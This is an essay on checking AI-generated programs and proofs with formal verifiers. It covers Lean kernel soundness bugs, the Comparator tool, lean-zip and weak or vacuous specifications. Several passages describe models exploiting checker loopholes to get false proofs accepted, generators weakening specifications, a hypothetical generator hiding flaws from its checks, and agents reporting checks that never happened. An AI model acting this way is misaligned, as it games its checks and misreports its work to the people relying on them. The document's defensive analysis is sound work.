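One line of proof covers infinitely many inputs, but it guarantees only what the theorem states, and the theorem does not cover names that begin with a slash. A function that always returned an empty list would also satisfy the theorem, so a person still has to judge whether the theorem is strong enough.

Repeated attempts don't weaken this check the way they weaken a test suite. A false statement has no valid proof, so even 1,000 attempts can't succeed if the kernel is correct. If the kernel has a bug, that many attempts may well find it. A rejection is less informative than a failed test, because the program may be correct even if the generator failed to prove it.

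George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a way for a computer to run code from strangers safely without monitoring it as it runs. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as which areas of memory the code may use, and the code's supplier attaches a proof that the code obeys it. The receiving computer works out from the code a logical formula that, if true, guarantees safety, and checks that the proof establishes that formula. This prevents a supplier from using a proof about some other program. If someone alters the code on the way, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy. Necula tried the method on network packet filters, small programs that decide which messages to let through. The proofs guaranteed that the filters used memory safely, but not that they picked the right messages.

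Edinburgh LCF, a proof system from 1979, already had a trusted kernel. Its programming language stopped any code from producing a theorem except through the basic rules of inference. This also saved working memory because the system didn't have to store whole proofs, according to the system's preface, quoted in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (Paulson, 2012). Lean does store whole proofs, and it can export a finished one to a file so that a program by a different author can check it again.

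### What each kind of tool makes one trust

In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), a small program called the kernel checks a complete proof. Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus automate much of the proof. They translate the program and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to a *solver*, usually Z3, which looks for an input that breaks the specification. If the solver reports that no such input exists, the program passes. Bounded model checkers such as CBMC, for C programs, also use a solver but consider only inputs up to a chosen size, or runs up to a chosen length.

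| Tool | What a pass establishes | What one has to trust, apart from the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant (Lean, Rocq) | The statement holds for every input | The kernel, and whatever compiles and runs the program |
| Solver-based verifier (Dafny, Verus) | The specification holds for every input | The translation into formulas, the solver, and whatever compiles and runs the program |
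| Bounded model checker (CBMC) | The property holds for every input within the bound | The translation, the solver, and the guess that nothing goes wrong beyond the bound |

Z3 is far larger than Lean's kernel, and Dafny accepts Z3's answer without a proof that a smaller program could check. Solvers do have bugs, and TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one in cvc5, a widely used solver. A misplaced overflow check could have invalidated the verification of zero-knowledge programs, which let someone show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier.

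Dafny and Verus also let a programmer state assumptions that the tool accepts without proof. These are useful while work is in progress, but a generator could use one to make a wrong program verify, so the checker has to search the finished code for them. Lean's equivalent is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof.

A bounded model checker takes the least effort because nobody has to write a proof. If a tester limits `unpack` to names of at most ten characters, the checker will find the `..` flaw at once but miss the hidden twenty-letter trigger.

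### How often models produce verified programs

Proofs used to take too much work for ordinary software. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the engineers behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. Solver-based tools reduce the amount of proof people have to write, but a solver can run for hours on a formula that looks easy, and users have to learn which formulas it can handle.

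The blogger then tried current models on a decompressor he had written in Lean for Zstandard, a common compression format. The decompressor relies on a table that it builds from a list of probabilities. The format's official description includes three sample tables to test against, but the theorem he wanted covers every table the function can build. It states that the table has the right size, that each symbol gets the number of entries its probability calls for, that every step leads to a valid entry, and that for each symbol exactly one entry leads to any given next one. Several models proved it in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota of a $20-a-month subscription. They first had to rewrite the table-building function because its original form was awkward to reason about. This was one person's trial on one small function, and he warns that the effort may scale poorly to larger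 systems.

Published success rates lag well behind current models' abilities. In DafnyBench, a model must fill in the hints Dafny needs to finish proofs for 782 programs. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, managed 68% when the benchmark appeared, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) mentions substantially higher results since then. The same paper cites a 27% success rate for Lean at the release of the larger vericoding benchmark, in which models write programs to match a given specification. Both figures are better read as minimums than as estimates of what a model can do in late 2026.

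A success rate also depends on what researchers count as success. In *SkillForge* (2026), GPT-5.5 writes a Dafny program and may repair it for up to five rounds, with 30 seconds for each verifier run. The paper counts how many final programs verify, how many verified on the first attempt, and how many also behave like a reference program. The last count is needed because a program can satisfy its specification and still do something its user didn't want.

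Models do better on mathematics. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* reports that, by Mistral's own figures, the free model solved every problem in miniF2F, which runs from school to olympiad level, and 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam university competition. Mistral also ran the model on 57 open-source projects, where it found five previously unknown bugs. Part of the difference is that mathematicians have already agreed on what their statements mean. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that, for software, someone must first write down how the application should behave, and designers can't foresee everything real users will do with it.

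### Making sure the statement hasn't changed

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes some statement, but when the generator supplies the statement along with the rest of the file, it may not be the one the user asked for. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example in which a file redefines the plus sign to mean multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since 1 × 0 = 0, but a reader sees a false sum that Lean has approved. The ordinary tools for checking a file don't catch this.

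Rute was referring to a recent case in which a DeepSeek model came across a bug that could make a common proof command leave a theorem out of the kernel's checks. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if a developer rewards a model during training for each theorem the checker accepts, the model will keep using any loophole it comes across, because the loophole earns the same reward as a proof.

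Lean's manual separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It recommends checking malicious proofs with a tool called Comparator. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, built Comparator for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs.

The user writes a *challenge* file with the theorem and no proof, and the generator supplies a *solution* file with the same theorem and a proof. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then works in this order:

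1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can change.
2. It exports the result to a plain data file.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way. The sandbox matters more here, because building a Lean file can run any code its author put there.
4. It compares the two exports and requires every definition that the theorem uses to be identical. A redefined plus sign would show up at this point.
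5. It checks that the proof rests only on axioms (statements accepted without proof) that the user has allowed, normally the three standard ones in Lean.
6. It runs the whole solution through Lean's kernel again, and on request also through *nanoda*, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Comparator's guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy. The user must never have built the solution on the same machine before, because that build could have tampered with the challenge. The sandbox must be secure, and the kernel must be correct, or at least one of the two kernels if the user turns on nanoda. The user also has to trust the operating system and the hardware.

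Verified programs need extra care because the user often leaves the program itself blank for the generator to fill in. Comparator can confirm that the program has the right name and type and that the kernel accepts the proof about it, but not that the program is what the user had in mind. Comparator's documentation tells users to have such programs checked separately, by a person if necessary.

### A compression library written and verified by agents

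In early 2026, ten AI agents working on their own wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level, compressing and decompressing the data returns exactly the original. Other proofs cover the compression method and the checksum that detects damaged data.

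kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems and the documentation, so that the attacker wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early, and took out an optional link to the ordinary C library. Then he gave the remaining code to a Claude agent along with a fuzzer and several tools that detect memory errors. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including decompression and the extraction of archives. It also wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on vulnerabilities found in zlib over the years. The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times.

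They found no memory errors in the Lean code of the library. They did find two other faults:

- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on while it runs, had an arithmetic overflow in the function that reserves memory. For an enormous request, the sum wrapped round to a small number and the runtime reserved far too little space. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 released until then.
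- The part of lean-zip that reads archive headers trusted a size stated in the archive without comparing it with the actual file. A misleading header could make the program ask for more memory than the machine had, and crash.

No theorem covered the archive reader, so its crash doesn't contradict anything the agents proved. The runtime bug is more serious because the runtime is part of the trusted base of every Lean program. There is a precedent in a 2011 study that tested C compilers, including CompCert, on random programs. As the blogger recalls, the study found no bugs in CompCert's formally verified optimisation stages but some in its unverified front end.

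The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but the theorems deserve only part of the credit because the campaign mostly tested the language and the runtime. Lean checks that a program stays inside its arrays, so Lean code avoids most memory errors even without proofs. The agent also credited Lean's type system in its summary of the code base. The round-trip theorem rules out a decompressor that returns the wrong text, an error that tools looking for crashes and memory errors would be unlikely to detect.

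The archive module, which is unverified, writes extracted files to disk, the job on which `unpack` fails. The campaign reported no such flaw in lean-zip, but the theorems the agents proved do not rule one out in that module.

### Bugs in the kernels

Kernels are programs, so they can have bugs. The most serious bugs let a kernel accept a proof of a false statement, a flaw logicians call *unsoundness*. One such bug casts doubt on every proof the kernel accepts, because any claim follows from a contradiction.

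In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of a falsehood that Rocq accepted, but none that Lean's official kernel accepted. That month Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, argued that several kernels are far harder to fool than one. Lean already had two other kernels, nanoda and lean4lean, the second of which is written in Lean itself. By the end of August, newer models had helped to find or exploit at least four bugs in Lean.

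| Fixed in 2026 | Class of bug | AI involved | Would a second check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check for stray variables in one kind of definition | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, Comparator was not affected |
| 28 July | Missing type check on some arguments of nested data types | An unnamed model | Yes, with an up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| 21 August | Equality test whose answers depended on earlier queries | OpenAI's internal models | Yes, nanoda rejected the false proofs |
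| 21 August | Wrong answer to whether an expression is a proposition | OpenAI's internal models | Not by nanoda, which accepted the false proof as well |

The July bug in nested data types drew the most attention. The Collatz conjecture claims that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it's even and tripling it and adding one when it's odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes extracts from de Moura's August postmortem that explain how. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of a data type. nanoda made that check, but a week-old copy of it failed to confirm a name in another kind of expression. The proof used a piece that Lean never checked and the old nanoda wrongly allowed.

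Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team had a fix an hour later. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug the week before, after a separate report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen that report. Lean (2026) warned in its release notes that the bug worked even through Comparator, and urged anyone who handles possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

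De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He adds that people who rely on this check need current versions of both programs. A second kernel adds little assurance if it copies the first one's errors. De Moura notes that lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because its treatment of these data types is a port of the official code.

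The August bug that nanoda shared with Lean's kernel is harder to reconcile with the March argument, because this one mistake was enough to make both programs accept the same false proof. According to Lean (2026), lean4lean probably did not have this bug. The first repair missed a second copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the official kernel, and a later change corrected it.

Within a month, two false proofs had got past both programs, one through separate bugs and one through a shared bug. De Moura's claim that several kernels are harder to fool than one still stands, since nanoda caught other false proofs that the official kernel accepted. But two kernels give less protection than two independent checks would, because their developers work from the same description of the logic and can make the same mistake, as often happens with separately written programs.

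Most of the bugs could be stopped without a second kernel. In the release of 10 August, Lean (2026) lists fixes for five definite soundness bugs, and only two of them could affect people using Comparator. The other three, including the one fixed on 22 July, required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel. Lean (2026) points out that such code already had more direct ways to pass off a bad proof.

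Lean's kernel also depends on other software. The release of 21 August fixed memory corruption in Lean's runtime that could have led to a proof of a contradiction on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. It also replaced an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, whose bugs could cause wrong results in rare cases. These faults did not affect kernels that use neither component, which is a good reason to have at least one kernel written in another language.

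### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Checking a long computation one logical step at a time is slow, so Lean offers *native evaluation*, which compiles and runs the computation and accepts the result without the kernel checking it. Proofs that use it also rely on the compiler and a large amount of library code being correct.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which describes a fault in a low-level Lean function for extracting part of a text. For an extreme input, the function's logical definition and its compiled code gave different answers. This made it possible to derive a contradiction in Lean, and from that a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. Anthropic's genuine formal proof of the theorem is 13 million lines long. Trail of Bits found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 as a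 code reviewer, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part in about three hours and the disagreement between the definition and the compiled code within five days.

The kernel worked correctly throughout. The editor marked the proof as accepted, but the list of axioms behind the theorem included an extra one that recorded the use of native evaluation. Anyone who printed that list in Lean would have seen it, and Comparator rejects any proof that relies on an axiom outside the permitted list. Lean's editor doesn't check the axioms or the statement on its own, but a user could do each check in seconds.

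### A proof of 17 million lines

The most demanding use of these checks so far was on a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It was too long for anyone to read in time to form a view. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and that Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

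Confirming the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records each check. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib, the mathematical library on which the proof builds, matched the official one byte for byte. The checker nanoda accepted the complete exported proof in under 28 minutes. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) adds that two separate tools found the proved statement identical to the one already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted, and that several more checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof.

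Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so a model related to the generator was operating the checkers. Agents have reported checks that never happened, so if he had been the only one to run them, the verdict would have rested partly on the agent's report. Dozens of other people built the library and got the same exported file, which removes that worry.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he wrote con-leche after the bugs of the summer. Lean's developers were also encouraging people to write more checkers at the time, and there were 36 by December. A verified checker avoids the kind of oversight that led the official kernel and nanoda to accept false proofs. But a program still had to check the proof about con-leche, and a compiler had to turn con-leche into executable code.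 Either could have a bug, so con-leche works best alongside the other checkers.

### What a proof leaves out

A theorem about a program's results normally doesn't cover how long the program takes to run. A proof that the answers are correct would not have caught the flaw in the password function from SusVibes, whose response times revealed usernames. Developers of cryptographic software sometimes prove that timing reveals no secrets, but this requires a separate theorem about a model of the processor.

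Specifications usually omit memory use and speed too. The round-trip theorem for lean-zip doesn't limit how much memory the program may use. ImperialViolet's decompressor runs ten times slower than the standard tool, although the theorems about its table are true. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss describes an extreme case in which a student has to write a program that returns a prime number larger than its input. The student proves that such a program must exist, then supplies one that loops forever, and Lean accepts it as having the right type.

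Compilation leaves another gap, because the theorem is about the definition in Lean but people run the compiled code. Lean replaces hundreds of functions with faster versions, many of them in C++, and assumes that each one matches its definition. Voss points out that Lean doesn't list these replacements the way it lists axioms, and that its compiler is much more complicated than its kernel. ImperialViolet tried to narrow the gap by proving that hand-optimised machine code matches Lean functions, but managed this only for tiny functions.

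A proof also assumes that the processor carries out its instructions as documented and that memory keeps what the program stored there. Other programs on the same machine can break a proof's assumptions, for instance by replacing a folder with a link to somewhere else after `unpack` checks a path but before it writes the file.

Proof checking works very well against a generator that makes mistakes, and lean-zip suggests that the remaining faults will mostly be in parts that nobody verified. If the generator optimises for acceptance, protection depends on fixing the statement in advance, restricting the axioms and keeping the kernels up to date. Breitner says he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. But the summer's discoveries show that models can find such bugs when asked, so a developer who rewards a model for accepted proofs should expect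 it to find one eventually.

A proof also protects better than testing against a generator that deliberately hides flaws, because a hidden trigger that violates the statement makes it false, so a sound kernel would reject any proof of it. The generator can then only exploit a bug that every kernel in use shares, or put the flaw in something the statement doesn't cover, such as timing, an unverified module or behaviour the specification omits.

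## Checking that the specification says what was meant

If a specification leaves out something the user wanted, even a perfect kernel will accept a program that gets it wrong. Many people look for bugs in kernels, and one fix protects all of that kernel's users, but most new programs need their own specification, which only one or two people may ever read.

### Two specifications that accept bad programs

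One of the main theorems about lean-zip, the compression library that agents wrote and verified, is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. These two functions have the same property:

```lean
-- Constructed for illustration.
def compress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data

theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) :
    decompress (compress data) = data := rfl
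```

Both functions return their input unchanged. The kernel accepts the proof, `rfl`, because the two sides are equal by definition. The theorem is still useful because it rules out lost or corrupted data, but it doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller or the functions to follow a standard format. If `compress` and `decompress` made matching mistakes, every round trip would succeed, but no other program could read the files.

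The evidence that lean-zip follows the zlib format comes partly from ordinary testing, since de Moura reports that it passed zlib's existing test suite. For a stronger theorem, the user would first write a slow, simple decoder from the published description of the format, then require that this decoder recover the original from whatever the compressor produces. The do-nothing `compress` would then fail, because most files are not valid compressed data. But the zlib format allows blocks that store data as it is, so a compressor that used only those blocks would satisfy the theorem while making every file slightly larger.

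A weak specification for `unpack` is more dangerous. Suppose it requires only that every file's contents end up unchanged somewhere on the disk. If the archive contains `../settings.txt`, `unpack` can overwrite a file outside the destination folder and still meet the specification, which doesn't restrict where files are written.

The obvious repair, requiring each file's contents to be at `os.path.join(folder, name)`, makes the specification worse. For a file named `../settings.txt`, the joined path is outside the folder, so `unpack` satisfies the new requirement and a safe program that refuses to write there violates it. The specification's author has made the same mistake as the program's author, assuming that the joined path is always inside the folder.

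Adding the requirement that nothing outside the folder changes exposes the conflict, because no program can satisfy both requirements on a hostile archive. The author then has to decide whether the program should skip a file that would be written outside the folder or reject the whole archive.

### Four kinds of fault

Specifications can go wrong in several ways, and only some of them cause trouble when someone tries to prove a program correct.

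| Fault | Example | What happens when someone attempts a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous: a trivial program satisfies it | The round-trip theorem on its own | The proof succeeds |
| Too weak: it excludes trivial programs but accepts some wrong ones | An unpacker specification that covers contents but not locations | The proof succeeds, even for the unsafe program |
| Mistranslated: it states something other than the request | The location rule that uses `os.path.join` | The proof fails for the program the user wanted and may succeed for a wrong one |
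| Contradictory assumptions: no input satisfies them | A rule for overdrawn accounts that stores balances as natural numbers | The proof succeeds for any program |

It is easy to accidentally give a theorem a condition that can never be true. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so an account balance of that type can never be below zero. A theorem that begins "if the balance is below zero" therefore covers no accounts, and Lean will accept a proof of it whatever its conclusion, even a false one.

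De Moura regards failed proofs as an advantage of formal verification because a wrong assumption shows up as a step that nobody can prove, and the designer then revises the specification. This works when the specification is too strict, but not when it is too weak, because a weaker specification makes the proof easier.

A generator can also narrow a theorem to make it easier to prove. The round-trip theorem for lean-zip covers only data smaller than a gigabyte, and de Moura explains that the agent chose this limit because it was enough to complete the proof. A human engineer would probably have removed it. The limit does little harm because it appears in the theorem's statement, where anyone can read it.

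### How often benchmark specifications are faulty

The largest study of programs written to formal specifications, *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025), collected 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Language models translated many of these from another formal language or from a description in words. In each task, a model receives a specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The study tested nine models, usually giving each five attempts per task and showing it the verifier's error messages.

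| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The researchers then examined five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source, at most 125 in all. In roughly 9% the specification was too weak, and in another 15% it was a poor translation. These rates probably overstate the problem in the whole collection, because the sample included only tasks that models solved, and a weak specification is easier to satisfy. A language model had compared the translated specifications with their sources before the experiment to catch such errors, but it evidently missed many of them.

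The models did nothing wrong in these cases, because the researchers had stopped them from changing the specifications, and a trivial program was a correct answer to a specification that allowed one. But the faults inflate the success rates. The table leaves out 4,006 Lean tasks from the FVAPPS collection, which the researchers reported separately because its specifications are weaker. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of those, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks, although the tasks may also differ in difficulty.

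Bursuc and colleagues found that the models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs, though their proving was improving quickly. On DafnyBench, which tests only proving, the best model's score rose from 68% to 89% in about a year, and 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one model.

### Verified programs with almost nothing proved

A generator that writes its own specification can pass a verifier without proving anything about the answers. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three questions that a single success rate hides, which they call failure surfaces:

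- *Verifier acceptance*: did the verifier accept the program?
- *Specification binding*: does the proof refer to the specification? They check this by looking for a *postcondition*, a condition that must hold when the program finishes, that names a definition from the separate specification file.
- *Semantic fidelity*: does the specification capture what the user asked for?

Li and colleagues built a system in which a model writes a program in Dafny and Dafny's compiler turns it into Python. A later study rebuilt the system with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model and ran it on three sets of programming puzzles, with ten attempts per puzzle.

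| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | About 11% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition names the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only basic facts about them, such as that they terminate. Vempaty and colleagues attribute this to the way people count successes, not to Li's system. The example in that system's prompt has no postcondition, only a few sample runs whose expected results Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs.

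The paper's headline result is the gap between 99.1% and 1.9%, but 5.3% is the safer figure for how many programs had proved something about their answers. A postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" is meaningful, but it fails the binding check because it doesn't name a definition elsewhere. The check can also pass a useless specification. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any non-negative result, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

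The researchers' own system, VCG, rejects any program that fails the binding check. To measure the remaining errors, they ran hidden tests on programs that VCG had fully verified and translated into Rust. Of 1,080 verified solutions to simple problems, 11.48% failed, as did 14.82% of 1,545 solutions to harder problems from the VeriContest benchmark. Faulty specifications could have caused these failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

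A second test checked the specifications of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) of them had specifications that passed VeriContest's checks. In most cases, then, the program worked but its proof was not good evidence of that.

Counting every attempt, VCG produced an acceptable program, proof and specification for VeriContest problems 7.79% of the time. The best published result on these problems was 5.51%, from GPT-5.5, though the two systems had different numbers of attempts. In the vericoding benchmark, where the models were given the specification, 44% of the Rust tasks were solved by at least one model. The two benchmarks use different problems, so having to write the specification may explain only part of the gap.

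### Turning a request into logic

Much of the weakening seems to happen when a model translates ordinary language into logic. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 303 C functions. VeriFast is a verifier that tracks which parts of memory each function may use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each received every function in three forms: one described its behaviour in words, another stated it formally, and the third added further formal details needed for the proof.

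VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 results. The researchers also compared each function's guarantee before and after the model's work. It was equivalent or stricter in 92% of cases and weaker in 4%. Of the 116 weakened guarantees, 114 were among the 909 results that started from descriptions in words (about one in eight), and 2 were among the 1,818 that started from a formal statement.

Two reviewers coded each result. When the request was in words, they disagreed more than 275 times before settling on a verdict, mainly because the sentences were ambiguous. If specialists who know the function can't agree on whether a formula means the same as a sentence, the 4% figure is uncertain.

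A faithful translation also preserves any weakness in the request. The paper's main example is a function that adds a value to the end of a linked list. Its description and the formal version both require the input and the result to be lists without cycles. A function that ignored the new value and returned the old list would satisfy both, yet the translation would still count as equivalent in the study.

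*Clover*, which Chuyue Sun and colleagues described in 2023, was an earlier attempt to catch translation errors. It checks whether a program, its formal annotations and its description in words all agree. A disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because a model that misread the request could repeat the same misreading in all three. The description should therefore come from the user.

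### Trying wrong programs and known answers

The most direct test of a specification is to try to prove that wrong programs meet it. A tester can write a few trivial programs, such as one that returns its input or an empty result. If a proof succeeds for any of them, the specification is vacuous. This applies mutation testing to the specification instead of the test suite. The do-nothing functions show that the round-trip theorem is too weak, and the original `unpack` exposes any specification that omits locations.

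If the proof fails, the specification may have correctly rejected the incorrect program, or the model may just not have found a proof. Running the specification, where possible, gives a clearer answer. VeriContest's method, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into a small program that returns true or false, then checks that it accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. In the largest-number example, the input 5, 3, 7 with the output 0 is enough to expose the faulty specification.

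As in any held-out test, the known answers should come from somewhere other than the generator. A user can also approve examples one at a time, since most people find it easier to judge whether a particular file should end up in a particular place than whether a formula is right. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* describes TiCoder, which uses tests to clarify what the user wants, and evaluates it with 15 programmers.

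Known answers can also expose contradictory assumptions. If any realistic input meets all the assumptions, they don't contradict each other. If the tester can't find one, the next step is to use the verifier to try to prove a falsehood from the assumptions alone. A successful proof confirms the contradiction.

### Writing the specification twice

Two people, or two unrelated models, can write specifications from the same request without seeing each other's work. The tester then tries to prove that each specification implies the other. Suppose the first requires an unpacker to deliver the contents unchanged, and the second also requires it to leave everything outside the folder alone. The second implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second, because an unpacker could deliver `../settings.txt` unchanged by writing it outside the folder. The user then only has to decide which behaviour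 is right for an archive containing that file.

De Moura recommends a related shortcut, using a program as the specification. The user and the model write a simple version that is slow but obviously correct, the model writes a fast one, and a proof shows that the two always give the same result. This suits sorting, searching and decoding, where a simple method is easy to write and the only difficulty is making it fast. A mistake in the simple version would still pass into the fast one.

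He also describes how researchers in Singapore used a tool built on Lean to verify Rabia, a method that lets a group of computers agree on a value. In doing so, they found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of Rabia that had gone unnoticed in two separate tools.

Separate authors can still leave out the same requirement, especially when the request doesn't mention it. If neither author thinks about hostile file names, the proof that their specifications are equivalent will succeed even though both are incomplete.

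### Putting the specification back into words

Translating a formal statement back into plain language lets people check it without reading logic. In the case Vojdani retells, this was how the user discovered that the model had changed the rule for a number sequence. The translation has to describe the formula as written, but a model that knows the original request may describe what the formula was supposed to mean.

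A check can pass without establishing the property it was meant to capture. *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) writes a C program along with statements about it, checks the statements with bounded model checkers, and adds the verified ones to the code as comments in plain English. In the paper's sorting example, one intended property is that a counter equals the total number of swaps. The corresponding check compares two variables immediately after the program copies one into the other, so it would succeed even if the program had miscounted. A comment claiming that the swap count was verified would then be false. The second check requires the final list to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the original numbers, so a program that replaced every number with zero would pass both checks.

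Viverra's guarantees apply to a reduced version of each program, in which a model has lowered the limits so that no loop runs more than five times. An error that appears only after a loop's fifth pass can therefore remain in the program the user receives, and the researchers ask for interfaces that make this limitation clear.

The comments help people understand the code. In a test with 400 completed tasks, crowdworkers with a background in information technology each saw a program and answered a multiple-choice question about it. For each of the ten questions, at least 20 workers saw the program with the comments and at least 20 saw it without them. Accuracy was higher with the comments on eight questions and the same on the other two. On one question, about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

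The researchers built each question around a verified statement, so the comments contained the information needed to answer it. The experiment shows that people can use a true statement about a program, but it doesn't test whether they notice when an important statement is missing or a comment describes a check inaccurately.

### Showing a person only the statement

A specification is often much shorter than the proof, so a person can read it closely and leave the rest to the verifier. In the linked-list example, the function has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of supporting annotations, while the specification takes two lines. The reader must also check the definitions those two lines use, because a wrong definition of "list" would change what they mean.

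People are not very good at checking whether a specification says what was meant, even when it is short. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged conditions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written about the results of short functions. They recognised correct conditions 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

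The paper's opening example shows why such errors are hard to see. A function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Under the model's condition, a yes answer requires two different values that close together. For the list 2, 2 the right answer is yes, but the condition rejects it because the values are the same. The condition also doesn't restrict the answer "no", so a function that always answers no would satisfy it.

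In the experiment, a condition counted as incorrect if it rejected some right answers. A proof attempt would often expose this fault, because a correct program couldn't meet the condition. Weak conditions don't cause failed proofs, so human judgement matters more for catching them. The programmers also rated how completely each condition described the function, but their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with a measure of how many bugs the condition would catch.

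Explanations in words didn't improve the programmers' accuracy overall. The programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, but poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did (4.25 compared with 3.99). Kaufman and Murali used small functions and older models, but there is little reason to expect longer specifications to be easier to judge. A reader is more likely to find a fault by working through a few awkward inputs than by comparing the formula with its explanation.

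### Which checks still depend on the generator

Each of these methods loses some or all of its value if the generator supplies the part that should be independent.

| Method | How it can still depend on the generator | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trying wrong programs | The generator chooses which wrong programs to try | Errors that nobody thought to include |
| Testing known answers | It supplies the answers | Faults on inputs outside the tests |
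| Writing the specification twice | It, or a related model, writes both versions | Omissions that both authors share |
| Translating back into words | It writes the translation | Requirements absent from the original request |
| Having a person read the statement | Its explanation guides the reader | Subtle errors in a plausible formula |

If the generator simply makes mistakes, even checks that aren't independent of it are worth running, just as self-review is. If training or repeated attempts reward it for verified programs, the user should settle the specification before the generator starts work. A weaker specification is easier to prove, so a generator that controls the specification will tend to drift towards weak ones, even without any intention to deceive. Checking for missing or trivial postconditions catches only the crudest cases.

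A generator that deliberately conceals flaws could write a specification that looks complete but omits the one requirement its program breaks. It could also choose test cases that avoid the gap and provide a reassuring translation. The strongest defence is an independently written specification, followed by testing whether the generator's specification rejects wrong programs that the tester has kept secret. Having a person read the generator's formula would probably not be enough, because programmers often missed errors that nobody had tried to hide.

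### What can be specified at all

*The Specification Spectrum* points out that proving a whole system correct requires a complete formal specification. Two short requirements are enough to specify a sorting function, but a web shop's behaviour depends on prices, laws, other companies' systems and customers' expectations, and nobody can list all of these in advance.

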